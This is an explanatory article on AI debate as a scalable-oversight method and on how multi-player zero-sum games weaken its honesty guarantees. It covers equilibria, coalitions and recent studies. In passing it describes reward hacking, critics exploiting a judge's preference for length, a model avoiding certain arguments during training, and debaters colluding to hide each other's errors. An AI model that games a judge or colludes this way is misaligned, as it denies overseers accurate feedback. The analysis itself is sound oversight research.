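# Zero-sum oversight games with more than two players

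## Two-player debate and how its reward extends to more debaters

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and the judge's verdict determines each debater's training reward. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose output is too long or too technical for their supervisors to assess. Ordinary training from human feedback rewards whatever looks best to the evaluator, including any flaws the evaluator misses. Debate tries to fix this by rewarding a second AI system for finding those flaws.

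Almost all of the theory of debate concerns two debaters with a zero-sum reward, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Two-player zero-sum games have unusually strong mathematical properties, and the argument that truth wins in debate relies on several of them. When three or more AI systems compete, the rewards can still sum to zero, but those properties may not hold.

### The 2018 debate game

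In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game in which two debaters see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum because each debater maximises its own probability of winning. After training, users need only the answers, because the debaters choose them in anticipation of a debate.

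The running example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration for and against every destination. Each chooses the point it expects to be hardest to answer, until one has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

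All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no single player gains by changing its own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium and stay near it. *AI safety via debate* points out that both debaters may argue for the same answer, so the rules don't require either one to defend a falsehood or fool the human.

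The mathematical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The analysis replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system gives this judge an answer with a supporting proof, the judge can solve problems in the class NP. With a second debater, the judge can determine whether Alice has a statement that no reply by Bob can defeat. Each further pair of turns adds another layer of "there is a move such that, for every reply". Irving and colleagues showed that with polynomially many turns, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as an alternating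 chain of this kind.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some very large number. She states the count for the whole range and for its lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice is truthful, she wins whatever Bob does. The judge only has to do a little addition and one primality test.

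The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. In the same paper's modest experiment, a small image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters picked the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. When the dishonest debater could change its answer as the pixels were revealed, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

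### What two-player zero-sum games guarantee

A game is zero-sum when the players' rewards always add up to zero. Any other fixed total is equivalent, because adding a constant to a player's reward doesn't change its choices. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give one debater a reward of r and the other 1 − r, and note that the equilibria are the same as with rewards that sum to zero.

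A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. This is the worst-case payoff of the strategy whose worst case is best, where strategies may include randomising. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, a player's security level equals the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. This payoff is called the value of the game, and the player receives it in every Nash equilibrium.

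The equilibria of such a game are also interchangeable, meaning that combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. To prove this, let u be Alice's reward, which Bob wants to minimize, and let (s, t) and (s′, t′) be two equilibria, with Alice's strategy written first.

- Alice cannot gain by leaving s when Bob plays t, so u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t).
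- Bob cannot gain by leaving t′ when Alice plays s′, so u(s′, t) ≥ u(s′, t′).

Together these give u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t′). Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the reverse inequality, so all these rewards and u(s, t′) equal a single number v. Against t′ Alice can never get more than v, and against s Bob can never push her below v, so neither gains by switching away from the pair (s, t′). The step about Bob works only because Bob's gain is exactly Alice's loss.

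The argument for truth relies first on the security level. The PSPACE theorem shows that the debater with the true answer has a strategy that wins against every opponent. Because the security level equals the value, the truthful debater gets at least the reward it can guarantee itself in every equilibrium, and the liar gets only what is left. Interchangeability means that a designer does not have to predict which of many equilibria a training run will settle on, or which debaters from separate runs will later face each other. The value alone is weak evidence of honesty, because in a symmetric debate it is half the total reward, and two liars can split that reward as evenly as two honest debaters.

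A worst-case guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a model in which a Proposer and a Responder debate over a sequence of T examples, and the Responder's worst-case loss is T whatever strategy it uses. Every strategy is therefore optimal by that standard, including useless ones. The paper also gives an example in which debaters that minimise their worst-case loss let many mistakes through, while debaters that minimise regret, their shortfall against the best strategy in hindsight, let few through. So the guarantee helps only if the truthful debater can secure more than it would get by playing badly.

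*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formalizes debate as a game. Chance selects a state of the world, both debaters observe it, and they choose answers simultaneously. They then argue in turn. The judge uses their arguments to choose one experiment to run on the world, then assigns rewards that sum to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the debate error. Once the answers are fixed, the arguing is a two-player zero-sum game, so a debater choosing its answer can treat the rest of the debate as a single number, the value of that game. If the order of speaking is random, the choice of answers reduces to a symmetric zero-sum game whose payoffs are these values. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting when every Nash equilibrium leads only to error-free answers, a demanding standard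 that suits a designer who cannot choose which equilibrium training reaches.

The simplest case in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the feature debate, shows how easily a debate can miss the truth. The world is a long list of features, and each argument reveals one of them truthfully. Each debater makes N arguments, and the judge updates by the rules of probability. If the answer depends on at most N features, truth wins, since either debater can reveal them all alone. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as possible. For example, if the question is whether all of a set of features are present, the honest debater must reveal every one, while the liar only has to talk about something else. If the answer instead depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, the judge stays at fifty-fifty until the last feature appears, and a debater's best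 answer is the uninformative "one half". The paper also models misleading evidence that takes one turn to raise and several to explain away. It gives a practical warning sign: if swapping the order of the speakers changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

Nobody breaks the rules or misplays in any of these failures. Zero-sum rewards make the debaters' behaviour predictable, but whether it is honest depends on the judge and the question.

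### Why the debaters' interests must be strictly opposed

Departing from zero-sum rewards, for instance by penalising both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively, can discourage debaters from pointing out real flaws. In an example of Kovařík's, a debater spots a fatal flaw in its opponent's answer, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater points out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but keeps quiet if confusion counts as a loss for both sides.

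To put numbers on the example, let a win be worth 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, and let p be the debater's chance of winning if it says nothing. Suppose that speaking confuses the judge one time in ten and otherwise raises the chance of winning to p + 0.05. If confusion means a draw, speaking is worth 0.9(p + 0.05) + 0.05, which exceeds p for any p below 0.95. If confusion means that both lose, speaking is worth only 0.9(p + 0.05), which exceeds p only if p is below 0.45. A debater with an even chance would get 0.545 from speaking under the first rule and 0.495 under the second, against 0.5 for silence. A debater that is further ahead has more to lose by confusing the judge, so if honest debaters tend to be ahead, the penalty gives them more reason to stay silent.

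Under the draw rule, the two rewards add up to 1 in every outcome. Under the penalty, they sometimes add up to 0, so both debaters have an interest in avoiding that outcome, even if it means leaving a flaw unmentioned. Rewarding both debaters when both propose good answers creates a similar shared interest. Opposed rewards don't fully prevent shared interests either, because two debaters that disagree about the odds can both expect to gain from the same move. Using two copies of one model removes most of these cases.

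*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It replaces persuasion with joint checking of where the AI systems disagree, and reports that judge accuracy rises by 12.9% on average and by as much as 27.5% in some conditions. This gain is substantial, but it does not settle what AI systems would do after long training on a reward they can raise together, the situation in Kovařík's example.

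### Two-player debate in 2025 and 2026

The main theoretical obstacle has been the gap between debaters with unlimited computing power and real ones. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two huge primes is not prime, but no known fast method finds its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide all the possible factors into intervals, and assert that each interval contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false but cannot say which. This obfuscated arguments problem is a direct counterexample to the central claim, because the honest debater cannot feasibly refute a lie that was easy to tell.

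*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoided the problem with a two-player zero-sum game in which the debater with the correct answer can secure the larger expected reward using only a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument in a form that a human could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) recovered the short, zooming-in style of the 2018 game by giving the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks the question into subclaims, and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover has the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. The game uses human judgement in the last round.

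Suppose the dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. The prover can do no better than pick one at random, and it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimator is off by only a tenth. If the prover repeats this one level down, the error shrinks to about a hundredth, so it cannot benefit from a flaw that it cannot locate.

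Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a set minimum reward against any estimator. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator using moderately more computation can hold the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. The honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion cannot easily be overturned by small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. For example, a claim about what most studies of a drug found is fairly stable when two thirds of them agree. Without stability, the protocol rejects even true arguments, which makes it less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their original definition of stability after finding an error in the main theorem.

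The equilibrium here is Stackelberg, meaning that the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. Under the stated conditions, the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. This protocol restores the original, stronger type of guarantee, a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the opponent does.

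In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer would have to show before relying on such results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs, written largely at the UK AI Security Institute, makes four main claims: training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases in any such equilibrium, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and the setting can tolerate that rate. The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, and they say that no strong safety argument along these lines is possible yet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*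 (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases depart from practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case follows a system through its whole life.

Debate experiments have had mixed results from the start. Up to 2024, debate helped mostly when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while listening to a single AI adviser did not improve it. Results varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not a statistically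 significant change.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. On code and logic problems, adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The sample is small, and the critic was free to agree with the answer and both sides could win, so the result is more about the value of a second opinion than about zero-sum incentives.

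Neither of those studies trained its models on the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as a fixed judge. When a single model trained against this judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then held steady. Training against an answer key reached 77.3%. The critics needed a word limit. In early runs without one, they wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A zero-sum reward can encourage this behaviour, since a debater can beat its opponent by exploiting the judge.

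### From two debaters to n

A small model can show what adding debaters changes. In it, n debaters simultaneously answer a yes-or-no question whose correct answer they all know. If all agree, each receives 1/n, whether or not they are right. If they disagree, the judge picks the correct answer with probability q, the judge's accuracy, and the debaters who gave the chosen answer share a prize of 1 equally. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

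Sharing the prize this way is the single-prize rule. The main alternative is the pairwise rule, under which every debater has a separate two-player zero-sum contest with each of the others and receives the sum of its results. In the yes-or-no model, two debaters who agree split their contest evenly, and two who disagree expect q for the correct side and 1 − q for the wrong one. With n(n − 1)/2 contests worth 1 each, the total is again fixed. Irving and colleagues had already considered pairing off many agents in 2018. With two debaters the rules coincide, and the expected rewards, the first debater's listed first, are these:

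| | Second debater correct | Second debater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First debater correct** | 1/2, 1/2 | q, 1 − q |
| **First debater wrong** | 1 − q, q | 1/2, 1/2 |

If the second debater is honest, the first gets 1/2 for honesty and 1 − q for lying. If the second debater lies, the first gets q for honesty and 1/2 for lying. In both cases, honesty is better exactly when q is greater than 1/2. Honesty is then dominant, the only equilibrium has both debaters telling the truth, and an honest debater's expected reward is at least half the prize against any opponent. When q is below 1/2, lying is dominant. When q is exactly 1/2, nothing a debater does affects its expected reward, so every combination of answers is an equilibrium.

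The advantage of honesty is q − 1/2 against either kind of opponent. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) recommends evaluating oversight methods by this kind of advantage, meaning how much more reward an AI system gets for arguing the true answer than the false one, rather than by the judge's accuracy alone.

Since Carro and colleagues always had one debater on each side, the accuracy of their human judges after the debate is an estimate of q. That accuracy was 57.6%, which gives honesty an edge of 7.6 points. This edge is small, given that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative presentation alone moved human verdicts by 8.6 points on a different task. An average can also mislead, because the condition applies to each question separately. If a judge is right 90% of the time on most questions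 but 30% of the time on a recognisable few, the debaters still learn to lie about those few.

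## What a zero-sum reward no longer guarantees with three players

Fixing the total reward is enough to oppose two debaters' interests, because one can gain only if the other loses. With three debaters, two can gain together at the third's expense even though the total is fixed, so most of the two-player guarantees no longer hold.

### A passive player can absorb any total

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that adding one player can make any game zero-sum. The extra player has no choices, and its payoff is minus the sum of everyone else's. The original players keep the same options and payoffs, so the equilibria don't change.

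In Kovařík's example of the hard-to-explain flaw, if both debaters lose whenever the judge gets confused, the designer could keep the total reward constant by giving the forfeited prize to a bystander. But the debaters' own rewards would be the same as before, so a debater with an even chance of winning would still keep quiet about the flaw.

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) makes the same point with a standard game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. In a debate version, Alice and Bob can mislead the judge only if they tell the same false story, and each prefers a different story. A third debater, Carol, cannot stop them and loses when they succeed. The payoffs below are for Alice, Bob and Carol, in that order.

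| | Bob tells story 1 | Bob tells story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells story 1** | 3, 2, −5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Alice tells story 2** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, −5 |

The payoffs in every cell sum to zero, but Alice and Bob still want to coordinate. Both telling story 1 is an equilibrium, and so is both telling story 2. In a third equilibrium, each tells its preferred story three fifths of the time and has an expected payoff of 6/5. If Alice follows the first equilibrium and Bob the second, they tell different stories and both get zero. Any other payoffs for Alice and Bob could also be put in a zero-sum table by setting Carol's payoff to minus the sum of theirs.

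*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a zero-sum reward still prevents all the players from gaining at once, but some outcomes can be better for every member of a smaller alliance. This can't happen with two players, because any alliance would include both of them.

### Odd One Out

The result in that table can also arise when no player is as helpless as Carol. In Odd One Out, a game that Hughes and colleagues used to test whether learning agents form alliances, all three players have the same choices and prospects. Each picks 0 or 1 without seeing the others' picks. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets the whole prize of 1. If all three agree, each gets 1/3.

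To find the equilibria, take one player and suppose that the other two pick tails with probabilities y and z. Picking tails wins the prize if both of the others pick heads and a third of it if both pick tails. Picking heads does the reverse. The expected payoffs are therefore

- tails: (1 − y)(1 − z) + yz/3
- heads: yz + (1 − y)(1 − z)/3

and the difference between them works out to ⅔(1 − y − z). The player should pick tails if y + z is less than 1 and heads if it is more than 1. At exactly 1, the choice makes no difference.

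Only two kinds of equilibrium satisfy this condition for all three players. In one, everyone tosses a fair coin and has an expected payoff of 1/3. In the other, one player picks heads, another picks tails, and the third plays any strategy. The third player always matches one of the others, so it gets nothing, and its pick decides which of them wins. If it picks one side for certain, the payoffs are 0, 0 and 1 in some order.

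The game therefore has no value in the two-player sense. A player can receive anything from nothing to the entire prize, depending on the equilibrium.

The equilibria are not interchangeable either. In three of them, two players pick heads and the third picks tails, with a different player picking tails each time. If each player takes its strategy from a different one of these three, they can all end up picking heads. That is not an equilibrium, because any one player could raise its payoff from 1/3 to 1 by switching to tails. The two-player proof fails here because Bob's gain may come from Carol instead of Alice.

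A player's security level in Odd One Out is zero, because if one opponent picks heads and the other picks tails, the player matches one of them whatever it does. The opponents don't need to randomise to do this; they only need to agree on who picks which side. Yet the fair-coin equilibrium pays the same player 1/3, so a player can no longer count on its equilibrium payoff if its opponents play differently.

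Part of the two-player result still holds with any number of players. In any equilibrium, no player gets less than its security level, because it could switch to the strategy that guarantees that much. With two players in a zero-sum game, the security levels add up to the total, so neither player can get more than its own. With three, they may add up to less, and they don't determine who gets the remainder, which in Odd One Out is the entire prize. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called a game with such a remainder essential (Forgó, 2004, *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*).

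A designer can therefore check whether the security levels under a reward rule add up to the total. If they do, every equilibrium gives each debater exactly its security level. Any combination of strategies that each guarantee a debater its security level is also an equilibrium, because if one debater switches strategy, the others still get at least their guaranteed amounts, so the debater that switched can't gain.

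### Nash and Shapley's poker game

The failures in Odd One Out, which is simple enough to look contrived, also occur in one of the first three-player games to be solved. Around 1950, Nash and Shapley analysed a version of poker with only two kinds of card, High and Low, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game*. Each player pays an ante and receives one card. The players take turns to pass or open with a fixed bet, and once someone has opened, the other two can call or fold. The player with the best card among those still in wins the pot, and tied players split it. If nobody opens, everyone takes back their ante.

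Nash and Shapley said a game has a value if each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. They then varied the size of the ante relative to the bet. Their results, assuming they missed no equilibria, were as follows.

| Ante divided by bet | Same payoffs in every equilibrium? | Equilibria interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Yes, there is only one | Yes |
| About 1.038 | No | Yes |
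| Between about 1.038 and 1.126 | Yes | No |
| About 1.126 | No | No |

When the ante is more than four times the bet, the game again has a value, which is zero for every player, because each can guarantee that much by always betting. Two properties that always occur together in two-player zero-sum games are independent of each other in games with three players.

The amounts are small. At a ratio of about 1.038, the second player's behaviour can move the third player's expected gain between 0.1230 and 0.1301 of an ante, at the first player's expense, without changing the second player's own payoff. The game lacks a single value only at particular ratios in the analysed range, so a designer who tested a few settings of a similar reward rule could easily miss the problem.

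A game can also have a value in this sense and still guarantee a player much less than that value. When the ante equals the bet, the only equilibrium gives the third player an expected gain of 0.1214 of an ante. Nash and Shapley calculated that this player could secure only 0.0156, about an eighth as much, if the other two joined forces. The amounts that each player can secure against the other two add up to −0.1245 of an ante rather than zero. A prediction that the third player will do well therefore depends on the other two playing independently.

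Nash (1951) assumed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that players act independently, without forming coalitions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may be able to gain by changing together.

### Why equilibria become hard to compute

Finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a linear programming problem, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and computers can solve it efficiently. In Forgó's example of a penalty kick, a kicker who must settle on a single direction can guarantee only five goals in ten attempts. A kicker who shoots right and left 41.6% of the time each, and down the middle otherwise, can expect about 7.2 goals against any goalkeeper. The goalkeeper can also choose a mix that allows no more than that. A linear program finds both mixes, because the highest expected score the kicker can guarantee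 equals the lowest limit the goalkeeper can impose.

With three players, this method no longer works. One player's expected payoff depends on the probability that the other two choose a particular pair of actions, which is the product of two unknowns. The equations for an equilibrium contain many such products, so they are no longer linear, and a solver can get stuck on partial solutions that don't lead to an equilibrium.

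Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even for two players, if their payoffs need not sum to a constant. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist for roughly the same reason that a path with a beginning must also have an end, but finding that end may mean following the path through an enormous graph. A PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and researchers widely conjecture that no efficient algorithm exists. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game can be turned into one by adding a passive player whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. A fast method for three-player zero-sum games would therefore also solve any two-player game.

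Equilibria can be hard to compute with current methods even in small three-player games. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, studied three-player Kuhn poker, which has four cards, one round of betting and a full game tree of 601 nodes. An earlier version of the paper's method had failed to solve the game within 24 hours. Ganzfried derived limits on the size of some auxiliary quantities in the equations, so that the solver had less to search. The solver then found equilibria in all eight configurations that used such limits, taking 0.64 seconds in the fastest and under 17 seconds in every one. Without any limits, it found nothing in five minutes. Tighter limits sometimes made the solver slower, and Ganzfried notes that tests on more games are needed to see how well the improvement generalizes.

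This is progress, but a debate in natural language has far more lines of play than a poker game with four cards. The method also finds only one equilibrium, and three-player Kuhn poker has infinitely many. Computing one equilibrium can't establish a claim about all of them, which needs a proof that covers every case.

Equilibrium strategies can still work well in practice. In the earlier study by Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, a program that played a fixed equilibrium strategy in three-player Kuhn poker won more in total than any of the ten programs from a university class in the same pool. Previous researchers had singled out this strategy as robust when opponents play other equilibria from a known family. The result suggests that a strategy can perform well without a guarantee, at least against opponents of that standard. It is weaker evidence about debaters who are rewarded in training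 for finding whatever works against the others.

### Correlated equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently, but sometimes some of them can do better by randomising together. Suppose Carol loses 1, shared between Alice and Bob, whenever all three pick the same side of a coin. If Alice and Bob follow the same coin toss, they can make her lose half the time whatever she does. If they toss separate coins, she can always find a side on which she loses at most a quarter of the time. Alice and Bob can coordinate without communicating by following a convention such as "heads if the question has an even number of letters", as long as Carol doesn't know about it.

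Joint randomisation also matters in Nash and Shapley's poker game. When the first and third players join forces against the second, their best play is to choose between two joint plans with probabilities 8/11 and 3/11. They cannot reproduce this mix by randomising separately. A security level therefore has to allow for opponents who coordinate their random choices, not only for opponents who are individually hostile.

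A correlated equilibrium extends this idea to all the players. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having heard its recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else. Writing π(a) for the probability of the combination a, and uᵢ for player i's payoff, the condition is that for every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

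Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions and the sum runs over all of them.

A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. Each player must decide before hearing its recommendation whether to follow the mediator or commit to one fixed action bᵢ. The condition becomes

Σ π(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

with the sum now over all combinations a. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. Both conditions are linear in the probabilities π(a), so a linear program can find a solution even with three players, although the list of combinations doubles with every debater added to a yes-or-no question.

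The coarse version of correlated equilibrium matters most for training. A no-regret learner's average payoff ends up at least as high as the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned. Hughes and colleagues note that when every player is a no-regret learner, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players need no mediator because their shared history correlates their actions.

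In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player does at least as well as its best fixed action would against the other's average behaviour, then each gets at least its security level. The two security levels add up to the total payoff, so each player gets exactly its own, and the two average strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

With three players, the players' average strategies can fail to form an equilibrium even when their joint play is one. Suppose the players of Odd One Out take turns, in a random order, at being the lone player on tails while the other two pick heads. This is a correlated equilibrium that pays each of them 1/3. A player told to pick heads would still get nothing if it switched, and a player told to pick tails wins by doing so. On average, each player picks tails a third of the time. But if each player randomised independently with those odds, any one of them could raise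 its expected payoff from 1/3 to 13/27 by always picking tails. A designer who saved only each debater's average strategy from play like this would end up with debaters that are not in equilibrium.

### What "in all Nash equilibria" means with three debaters

*AI safety via debate* expresses the hope that debaters tell the truth "in all Nash equilibria", but this is harder to support with three debaters. The truthful debater still has its guarantee, but that guarantee may be worth nothing, and the split of the remaining reward between the other two can vary between equilibria.

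Odd One Out can be read as a debate over a yes-or-no question, with the single-prize rule and a judge who always sides with a lone dissenter. If all three debaters are honest, each gets 1/3, but any one of them could take the whole prize by lying. Every equilibrium therefore has some chance that at least one debater answers falsely. This judge is obviously a bad one, but with two debaters no judge could have this bias, because neither side of a disagreement would be in the minority.

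A second argument in *AI safety via debate* also depends on having two players. Debaters might remember earlier debates and use them to make better decisions in later ones. The paper argues that this does not change optimal play, because the games are zero-sum and a debater loses nothing by treating each one separately. The argument is sound with two debaters because each can secure the value of the game in every debate, so no understanding they develop over a series of debates can leave both better off.

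Suppose a third debater, Carol, joins Alice and Bob. Alice and Bob each get 2 if both overlook the other's errors and 1 if both expose them. If only one exposes the other, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Carol loses whatever Alice and Bob gain in total, so the game is zero-sum. In a single debate, Alice and Bob each do better by exposing errors, whatever the other does. In a long series, each can stay silent until the other exposes an error, and then expose errors in every later debate. Breaking the silence gains a debater 1 now and loses it 1 in every later debate, so neither benefits from breaking it if each gives the next debate at least half the weight of the current one. Memory across debates is harmless in the two-player game, but here it lets Alice and Bob cover for each other.

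The safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues relies on the system being wrong only rarely in any approximate equilibrium that training might reach. With three debaters, the developer would need to show that an honest equilibrium exists, and would also need reasons to expect that training will reach it and stay there and that the debaters will not later do better by coordinating.

Making honesty strictly dominant can avoid the problem of choosing among equilibria. A debater that lied even occasionally could then gain by always being honest. Honest play would be the only Nash equilibrium and the only coarse correlated equilibrium, the kind that no-regret learners approach. In the yes-or-no model, the pairwise rule makes honesty strictly dominant for any number of debaters whenever q is above 1/2, because honesty is the better choice in each separate contest.

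## Coalitions against the remaining debater

Two of three debaters form a coalition when they coordinate their strategies at the third's expense. Cooperative game theory studies what such groups can secure and how their members might divide it.

### The three-person majority game

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's simplest example has three players, here Alice, Bob and Carol, who each name one of the others as a partner. If two of them name each other, the third player pays them a total of 1, which they split equally unless they agree on a different split. If no two players name each other, nobody pays.

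Game theorists analyse coalitions by working out how much each one can secure whatever the other players do. In the majority game, a single player can secure −1, a pair can secure 1, and all three together get 0. Forgó defines the core as the set of divisions of the total that give every coalition at least as much as it could secure by itself. Suppose a division giving Alice *a*, Bob *b* and Carol *c* is in the core.

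- The three pairs require a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.
- Adding these together gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3.
- But the rewards sum to zero, so a + b + c = 0, which is a contradiction.

The core is therefore empty, and the bargaining has no natural end. Whichever pair forms, the player left out can offer one of its members a better deal and still gain. If Alice and Bob agree on 1/2 each, Carol, who would otherwise get −1, can offer Bob 3/4 and keep 1/4. Alice can then win Carol over by offering her 1/2. Bob is now left out, and he can make a better offer to either of them.

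The core is empty in every zero-sum game whose security levels add up to less than the total. If a coalition and the remaining players can each coordinate fully, the amounts the two sides can secure add up to the total. A division in the core would have to give each side at least the amount it can secure, so each side would get exactly that amount. Since any single player can be one of the sides, every player would get exactly their security level, and some of the total would be left undivided. An example is Odd One Out, where a lone dissenter takes the whole prize. Each player's security level is zero, and the total is 1.

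Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a weaker kind of stability, which applies to a set of divisions instead of a single one. In the majority game, one such stable set contains the three divisions in which a pair splits its gain evenly. No coalition would move from one of these to another, because only the player who had been left out would gain. From any other division, some coalition would move to one of the three, because at least two players must be getting less than 1/2 and would both gain by pairing up. The theory thus predicts that a pair will split the gain evenly, but not which player will be left out.

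Even that prediction is uncertain, because the majority game has other stable sets. In some of them, one player gets a fixed reward, perhaps −1, while the other two bargain over the rest. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted these as social conventions that exclude one player. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* shows that some larger games have no stable set.

### When partners cannot pay each other

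Carol's offer to Bob works only if they can split their reward unevenly. Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961) describes the core, for games in which players cannot transfer rewards, as the set of outcomes from which there is "no tendency to move away". A coalition can upset an outcome only if it has a joint strategy that makes every member better off.

With a fixed even split, Carol can offer Bob no more than the 1/2 he already has, so he has no reason to leave Alice. The outcome in which Alice and Bob each get 1/2 and Carol gets −1 is then in the core.

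This case resembles debate more closely than the case with free bargaining does. The judge's verdict and the reward rule determine what each debater receives, and debaters cannot normally share their rewards with each other. A coalition of debaters may therefore be more stable than the empty core suggests, although its members could still trade favours across several debates.

Partners can also cooperate when only one of them can win. Loeb (1996), in *Stable Winning Coalitions*, studied games in which players take turns, see every move, and compete for a single prize that they cannot share. In nearly all three-player games drawn from a random model, no player can force a win alone, but any two can stop the third. Loeb calls a coalition stable, roughly, if it can guarantee that one of its members wins, every member has a chance of being that winner, and it contains no smaller stable coalition.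 Every such game has at least one stable coalition, and no stable coalition includes all the players.

### Equilibria that withstand joint deviations

Several equilibrium concepts extend Nash's test from single players to groups. In each case, the players outside the group keep their strategies fixed.

- In Aumann's strong equilibrium, no coalition can change its strategies in a way that makes every member better off.
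- In a coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, a deviation counts only if the coalition's members would stick to it. An agreement that some of them would immediately break is no threat.
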